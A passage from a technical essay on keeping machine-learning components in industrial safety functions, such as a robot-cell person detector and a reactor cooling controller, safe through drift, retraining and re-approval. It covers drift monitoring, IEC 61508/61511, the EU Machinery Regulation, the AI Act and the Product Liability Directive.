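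That requirement strengthens the case for a second, diverse channel, one that detects people by a different physical principle. AMLAS supports this approach by allowing the builder to set less demanding requirements for the model where other equipment provides redundancy. The conventional choice is a light curtain or laser sensor, which *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) describes as standard equipment for robot cells. A laser scanner also slows the arm for trolleys, so a builder might prefer a thermal camera, which can distinguish a warm person from a cold trolley. *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (2024) proposes such a sensor but evaluates it only under controlled conditions. On a hot day or near a furnace, the camera may barely distinguish a person from the background.

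Two cameras of different kinds still share some failures. Suppose that tests support a miss rate of 1% for each. If they failed independently, both would miss 0.01% of approaches. But if a pallet hides the person from both cameras in 5% of the ordinary camera's misses, the joint rate is

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06%

which is six times higher. At ten approaches an hour, this means about 0.006 dangerous failures an hour, when SIL 2 allows fewer than 0.000001. The second channel therefore has to provide most of the protection. A certified laser scanner can do this if it covers all the space in which the arm could hit someone, which leaves the area further out to the camera model. The builder gives up full speed when a trolley is very close to the arm but keeps it elsewhere.

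Others would not accept a learned safety function at all for now. Myklebust and colleagues expected such functions only in rare cases, and Alexeev suggests that AI is not yet reliable enough. Their caution is reasonable, because nobody can test a single detector enough before selling it to show that it misses only one approach in ten million. But without a model, workers who find that a scanner stops the arm for every trolley may start to bypass it. That is a good reason to let a model reduce unnecessary slowdowns in the outer area, but it does not justify letting the model alone decide whether the arm may move at full speed within reach of a person. The published evidence does not yet support that use at SIL 2.

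## Handling drift, retraining and re-approval

The evidence for an approval covers one version of a model in one state of the plant. Plants age and engineers retrain models, so staff later have to judge whether the approval still holds. They can only do that if they notice that performance has changed.

### Why failures come too late

Suppose the reactor's trip relies on a learned estimate of unreacted feed and has to act ten times a year. After a change of supplier, the trip's probability of failing on demand rises from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², so it now fails about once in ten years. If staff rely on a failure to reveal the problem, that failure may also burst the vessel, and they have only a 10% chance of seeing one in the first year and an even chance of seeing one within almost seven years.

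Engineers can calculate how much delay they can afford. If the estimate is bad for d days before someone corrects it, the trip's average probability of failure over that year is

p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) · d / 365

where p₀ is the probability before the change and p₁ the probability after it. In this case a delay of 40 days doubles the average, to about 2×10⁻³.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026), a framework for comparing drift detectors, counts an alarm as a true detection only if it comes within a fixed window after the drift begins, and as a false alarm otherwise. The framework measures the window in data points, but for a safety function it makes more sense to use the longest delay that keeps the average within the target.

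### Testing inputs and outputs

The easiest check compares recent inputs with the training data. A program calculates how different they are and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms, as *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains. False alarms also add up across sensors. If a plant tests 20 sensors once a day, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will get one false alarm a day on average.

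Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data and counted the days on which a method raised an alarm even though nothing had changed. Nobody seems to have published comparable false-alarm figures from operating plants. The table gives the averages for three of the five methods tested. The population stability index compares histograms, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the third method trains a classifier to tell new data from old.

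| Records per day | Stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When Singh shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days and the classifier on up to 46%. A fourth method raised very few false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts. Singh concludes that a stricter threshold, corrected for the number of inputs, substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed no-drift figures are the same with and without the correction.

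Results in a plant are likely to be worse than these. Singh drew each day's records at random, whereas 200 reactor readings taken a second apart cover little more than three minutes of one batch and closely resemble each other. Engineers would do better to measure sample size in batches rather than readings.

Input tests can also miss the most common kind of ageing. As minerals build up on the reactor's jacket, the controller opens the cooling valve further and the temperature looks normal. The change appears in the controller's output, because the valve now has to open to 40% to provide the cooling it used to provide at 30%. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods in medicine, describes this kind of output check as the fallback when the correct answers are unknown. The check shows that something has changed, but an operator still has to find out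 whether the cause is mineral buildup or warm weather.

### Comparing the model with physics and other sensors

A physical model can help to distinguish the two. For the reactor, engineers can calculate how well the jacket conducts heat:

h = F · c · (T_out − T_in) / (T − T_w)

F is the flow of cooling water, c its heat capacity, T_in and T_out its temperatures at the inlet and outlet, T the vessel temperature and T_w the average water temperature in the jacket. Warm weather changes the water temperatures but should hardly affect h. Suppose deposits reduce h by 1% a month and the estimate of h from a single batch varies by 5%. Averaging 25 batches reduces that variation to 1%, so a 3% decline becomes visible after three or four months. The engineers need to keep the value of h from commissioning as their reference. If they refit the physical model to recent data every month, its value of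 h will fall as the deposits build up, and the model will never give a warning.

*BALLAST* (2026), a design for defending industrial control systems against attack, relies on a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant. To imitate wear, the researchers changed the actuator settings in the twin and left the simulated plant as it was. Beyond about 15% drift, the twin needed retraining. They estimate that this would take two to four days but did not measure it. A simpler check in the design compares measured changes in volume with the actuators' nominal rates. They did not test that check under real wear, so it may flag a worn pump as an attack.

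Where no good physical model exists, engineers can compare several learned models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between models as the alarm in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. On standard benchmarks and hospital data, their method gave few false alarms when the data shifted without harming performance. This is useful because many changes in a plant are harmless. But models trained on the same plant log can all give the same wrong answer.

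A laboratory sample eventually supplies the value that a soft sensor should have estimated. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) warns that sampling, analysis and retraining may take hours or days, and that the biased estimates can affect control and alarms in the meantime. It proposes a separate layer that infers the likely cause of the error from shift logs and maintenance records and adapts the estimate. A plant that installs such a layer should treat it as part of the model, because the number that reaches the trip then depends on the layer as well as on the estimator's frozen parameters.

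The robot cell produces much more data than the trip if a laser scanner protects people and the camera model only controls speed further out. Staff can then count the model's misses by comparing its log with the scanner's. With ten approaches an hour and a miss rate of 1%, they should find about ten misses in 100 hours, or 1,000 approaches. The table shows the effect of different alarm limits if the cell runs 4,000 hours a year and the miss rate doubles.

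| Misses per 1,000 approaches that raise an alarm | False alarms | Average time to notice the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | About one a year | 130 hours |
| 20 | One in seven years | 190 hours |
| 24 | One in 200 years | 470 hours |

These figures assume that misses are independent. If one worker in an unusual jacket accounts for most of them, false alarms will be more frequent, though someone should still investigate why the model misses that worker.

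### Staged challenges

Staff can also create demands on purpose. Every week, a tester might walk, kneel or lie near the robot arm 20 times while the arm is locked at a safe speed. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, the 20 trials have an 88% chance of revealing at least one miss. If it has risen only to 1%, the chance is 18%, and the first miss will take five or six weeks on average. These tests therefore work well for detecting a sudden large failure, such as a camera knocked out of position, but poorly for detecting slow decline.

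The challenge has to go through the real camera. A frozen model always gives the same answers to the same recorded images, so replaying last year's video every Monday would produce a perfect record without testing the effects of the lens, the lighting or the new jackets.

A drift alarm should reduce the model's control authority even before anyone has found the cause, for example by slowing the arm or handing the reactor's valve to a PID controller. For high-risk systems directly under the AI Act, Article 26(5) also applies. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a company that has reason to think such a system presents a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend the system's use. A drift alarm does not prove that a risk exists, but a company that ignores repeated alarms will find it hard to claim that it had no reason to think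 there was one.

### Changes under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

The usual remedy for drift is a new version of the model, and each set of rules has its own test for whether that change needs a fresh assessment.

IEC 61508 requires an *impact analysis* before engineers change safety software. They work out what the change could affect, return to the earliest development step involved and repeat the work from there. IEC 61511 requires *management of change*, meaning that somebody reviews and approves a change to the safety instrumented system before staff make it. Like-for-like replacement, such as fitting a new thermometer of the same type, is exempt. Plant staff also have to compare actual demands and failures with those assumed in the design.

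With conventional code, an impact analysis often saves work, because an engineer can show that a new alarm message does not affect the trip limit. Retraining a model can alter every parameter. The analysis can still exclude the valve and the wiring, but it can't confine the change to one part of the model, so the engineers have to test the whole model again.

The reactor's cooling controller is outside the safety instrumented system, and plants often retune ordinary loops without a formal review. A new version of a learned controller should still get one, because it may double the number of demands on the trip, and the engineers wrote the trip's specification with an expected number of demands in it.

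### Substantial modification of a machine

The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment only after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(16) defines as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

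The last condition makes the definition narrow for software. Suppose a factory retrains its person detector without the builder's knowledge, and the new version misses twice as many kneeling workers. The change was unplanned and increased the risk. But if the sensible response is to reinstall the old version, the change probably does not "require" new protective devices. The legislators evidently had in mind physical changes, such as fitting a more powerful motor that then needs a better fence. An authority could argue that a detector that misses more people always calls for additional protection. That reading suits the purpose of the law better, though it fits the wording less well.

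Annex III also requires the machine to be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. For five years after each upload, its log must make the intervention and the version of the safety software traceable. Records of a self-evolving system's decisions need to be kept for only one year, so an investigator in the third year could learn which version was running but not what it decided. The rule also refers to versions "uploaded", but a system that keeps learning changes its own parameters without uploading anything. A careful builder would save the parameters anyway. For five million parameters at four bytes each, daily copies over five years take about 37 gigabytes, which costs very little to store.

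### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but with a different test. Under Article 3(23), a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if the same company continues to use the system. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

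Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system "and its performance" do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The exemption does not mention frozen models, but including them is hardly necessary because planned retraining already falls outside the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23).

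These provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, and according to the text on EUR-Lex, Article 43 is not one the Commission must carry over. The robot cell's builder must therefore rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation. But the AI Act's quality management article requires procedures for managing modifications, so the Commission could introduce more detailed rules through that article.

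The AI Act's transitional rules may encourage companies to keep old models. High-risk systems installed before the Act's requirements start to apply become subject to them only after "significant changes in their designs". It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new data changes its design. To be sure of avoiding the new duties, a company could leave a drifting pressure estimator untouched, contrary to what the legislators intended.

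### Five events under three sets of rules

The AI Act column in this table applies to high-risk systems that it covers directly, such as an estimator that protects a pressure vessel.

| Event | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant ages, model stays frozen | No change to approve; the plant must compare performance with the design's assumptions | No modification | No modification; provider and user must monitor |
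| Technician recalibrates a sensor | Maintenance, unless the model depended on the old readings | Normally planned maintenance | Normally planned |
| Engineers retrain on new data | Impact analysis and new tests of the whole model | Substantial only if unplanned, riskier and in need of new protection | Substantial if unplanned and compliance or purpose changes |
| Engineers install a new architecture | Return to the design stage | Same test as for retraining | Substantial, unless the first assessment covered it |
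| Continuing learner updates itself daily | A modification every day, which the usual procedure cannot handle | Not substantial if planned; Annex III forbids changes that could create a hazard | Exempt if fixed in advance and documented |

None of the three treats ageing as a change that needs approval, although it may do more harm than the retraining that would correct it. The AI Act comes closest, since Article 44(3) requires a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements to suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. But the notified body can act only once it learns of the problem, and it does not continuously monitor the system in the factory.

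The recalibrated sensor looks harmless but can be the most awkward of the five cases in the table. Suppose the vessel thermometer read 1 °C too high throughout the year when engineers collected the training data. The controller learned to allow for an error that nobody knew about. A technician then corrects the thermometer, as the maintenance manual prescribes, and the reactor starts to run a degree too hot. The manual for a learned component should therefore list the instruments the component depends on, and calibrating any of them should trigger a quick check of the model.

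### Approving a change in advance

A company that wants to retrain regularly could ask for approval of its retraining procedure at the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows this for medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

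A plan for the reactor's cooling controller could use the same structure. It would permit only retraining the same network, with the same three inputs and reward, at most four times a year. Adding a second actuator, raising the target temperature or changing the reward would fall outside the plan.

The method would specify which data to use and which to discard, such as data from any day when two thermometers disagreed. Each candidate would then go through a fixed set of simulated disturbances, including a failed pump and a stuck sensor, with both a clean and a dirty jacket. It would have to keep the temperature below an agreed peak and the estimated demand rate within the trip's specification. For two weeks, it would propose valve positions while the old version stayed in control. Operators would keep the old version installed and have written authority to switch back to it.

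The impact assessment has to consider the cumulative effect of updates. If each version may be 2% worse than the one before, the tenth may be 22% worse than the approved version. The plan should therefore compare every candidate with the approved version as well as with its predecessor. It should also cover changes of use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system can become high-risk when someone applies it to a new purpose. An energy scheduler that gains control of the cooling pumps would be an example.

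The American precedent has limits. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, but many European manufacturers assess their own products, so the company that writes the plan may also be the only one to approve it. A reactor controller also affects the data used to train its successor, which is less of a problem for software that reads X-rays.

### Limits on parameters and limits on behaviour

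A supplier's promise that no update will move any parameter by more than 1% guarantees very little about how the controller will behave. Suppose the opening of a cooling valve is the difference between two large signals inside the network, 1,000 and 960, which gives 40%. If an update lowers the first signal by 1% and raises the second by 1%, the result is 990 − 969.6, or about 20%, which halves the cooling. Large parameter changes can also be harmless, since an engineer can swap two neurons together with all their connections and leave every output exactly the same.

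A useful limit has to apply to what the controller does. Because this controller has only three inputs and no memory, engineers can compare the old and new valve openings across its whole input range. An uneven limit works better than a uniform one, say 15 percentage points more cooling but only 2 points less. A dirty jacket needs the valve to open 10 points further to remove the same heat, and a uniform limit of 5 points would block that correction. The engineers still need the simulations, because the effects of small differences add up over time. In a reactor where full cooling lowers the temperature by 5 °C per minute, 5 points less cooling lowers it by 0.25 °C less per minute. If nothing corrected this, the temperature would rise from 80 °C to the trip limit in 40 minutes.

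Nobody can check the person detector on every possible image, so its plan would have to limit the miss rate on a set of test images. After many updates, the developers may have unintentionally tuned the model to those images. An advance plan is therefore much easier to justify for the reactor controller than for the detector.

Taken literally, the exemption in Article 43(4) requires a provider to fix the changes themselves in advance, which is impossible for a system that learns from future data. The exemption makes sense only if fixing the limits of the changes is enough. A provider who relies on that reading should state limits on the system's behaviour and block each update until an automatic test confirms that the updated model stays within them. The system then becomes a quick succession of frozen models, which is probably the only form an assessor could accept.

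### What evidence survives retraining

Retraining breaks the assumption that the software stays the same, so if a detector caught 300 staged approaches without a miss, that result does not count as evidence for its retrained replacement. If retraining is frequent, a company may never collect enough evidence for any one version. A claim at the edge of SIL 1 needs 300,000 hours without a failure. A company that retrains every three months, and runs each robot cell for 1,000 hours in that time, would need 300 cells to collect those hours before the next version replaces the current one.

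Much of the other work remains valid, including the hazard analysis, the hardware failure rates and the labelled images, as long as the change does not affect them. The company can also test the new detector on the recorded approaches, since the detector's output does not affect how the person in the video walks. However, the developers must not have trained on those recordings, and the recordings must still resemble the factory. Often they no longer do, because a change in the factory is usually why the company retrained.

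Recordings are much less useful for the reactor controller. The log shows how the temperature responded to the old controller's valve movements, but a new controller would have moved the valve differently and produced different temperatures. Engineers have to test the new controller in a simulator or begin again with cautious trial operation.

A good record of earlier updates is also some evidence in favour of a new one, though weaker evidence than a supplier may suggest. If ten successive versions all turned out well, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad versions is still 26%.

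### Who becomes the manufacturer

A plant operator that retrains the detector in a robot cell may take on the manufacturer's duties. Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of business counts as its manufacturer. The operator then has to declare conformity on its sole responsibility and, if the detector requires it, find a notified body. If the cell is part of a larger production line, these duties cover only the machines whose safety the change affects. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that the new definitions will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. Even an operator that expects its change to be minor has to make this assessment, since it can't otherwise show that the change was not substantial.

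The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, whom Article 17 treats as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance. A dealer who retrains detectors for customers is therefore more likely to take on a manufacturer's obligations than a factory that retrains its own.

Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider loses that role for the modified system but must still cooperate, for instance by disclosing known limitations and giving technical access for testing. The July 2026 amendment added fines for providers that refuse, but these can apply only once the high-risk rules do, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Suppliers that clearly ruled out turning their product into a high-risk system are exempt from this duty. If a vendor puts such a clause in the contract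 for a quality-monitoring soft sensor, a plant that later connects the sensor to a trip may get no help. The Machinery Regulation contains no similar duty to cooperate, so a factory that becomes the manufacturer of its robot cell may have to describe training data it has never seen.

### Liability for products that keep learning

Civil liability for injuries follows partly different rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so after a reactor explosion a worker could claim for burns and a neighbour for a damaged car, but the company could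 not use it to recover the cost of the reactor.

A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. It must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a person detector, has failed to do so. The directive does not say that harmful learning is always a defect. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, observes that the directive pays limited attention to continuous learning, so courts will have to work out when harmful learning counts as a defect.

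Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. They lose that defence if the cause was still within their control and was either software or the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes being able to supply updates. A vendor that can remotely update a frozen model and sees it drift may therefore be liable if it fails to act.

A vendor also counts as controlling a modification if it authorises somebody else to make it. A vendor whose advance plan lets customers retrain the reactor controller may avoid a new conformity assessment, but it probably remains liable for the versions those customers produce. It has a much better defence if a customer retrains the controller without permission.

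The plant's own liability is then less clear. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. But the directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product not previously on the market. A factory that retrains a robot cell it bought years ago and keeps using it does not obviously fit that definition. A court could treat the modified cell as a new product, or leave the injured worker to claim against the employer under national law.

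If the modifier does count as a manufacturer, it can still avoid liability by proving that the defect concerned a part it had not changed. This defence works if a factory has retrained the detector and the arm's brake fails. It helps much less if the detector misses someone, because retraining may have altered every parameter. To show that the old version would have missed the same person, the factory needs the old parameters and the images from the accident. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company therefore has good reason to keep its old versions for longer than the five years that the machinery rules require for the log.
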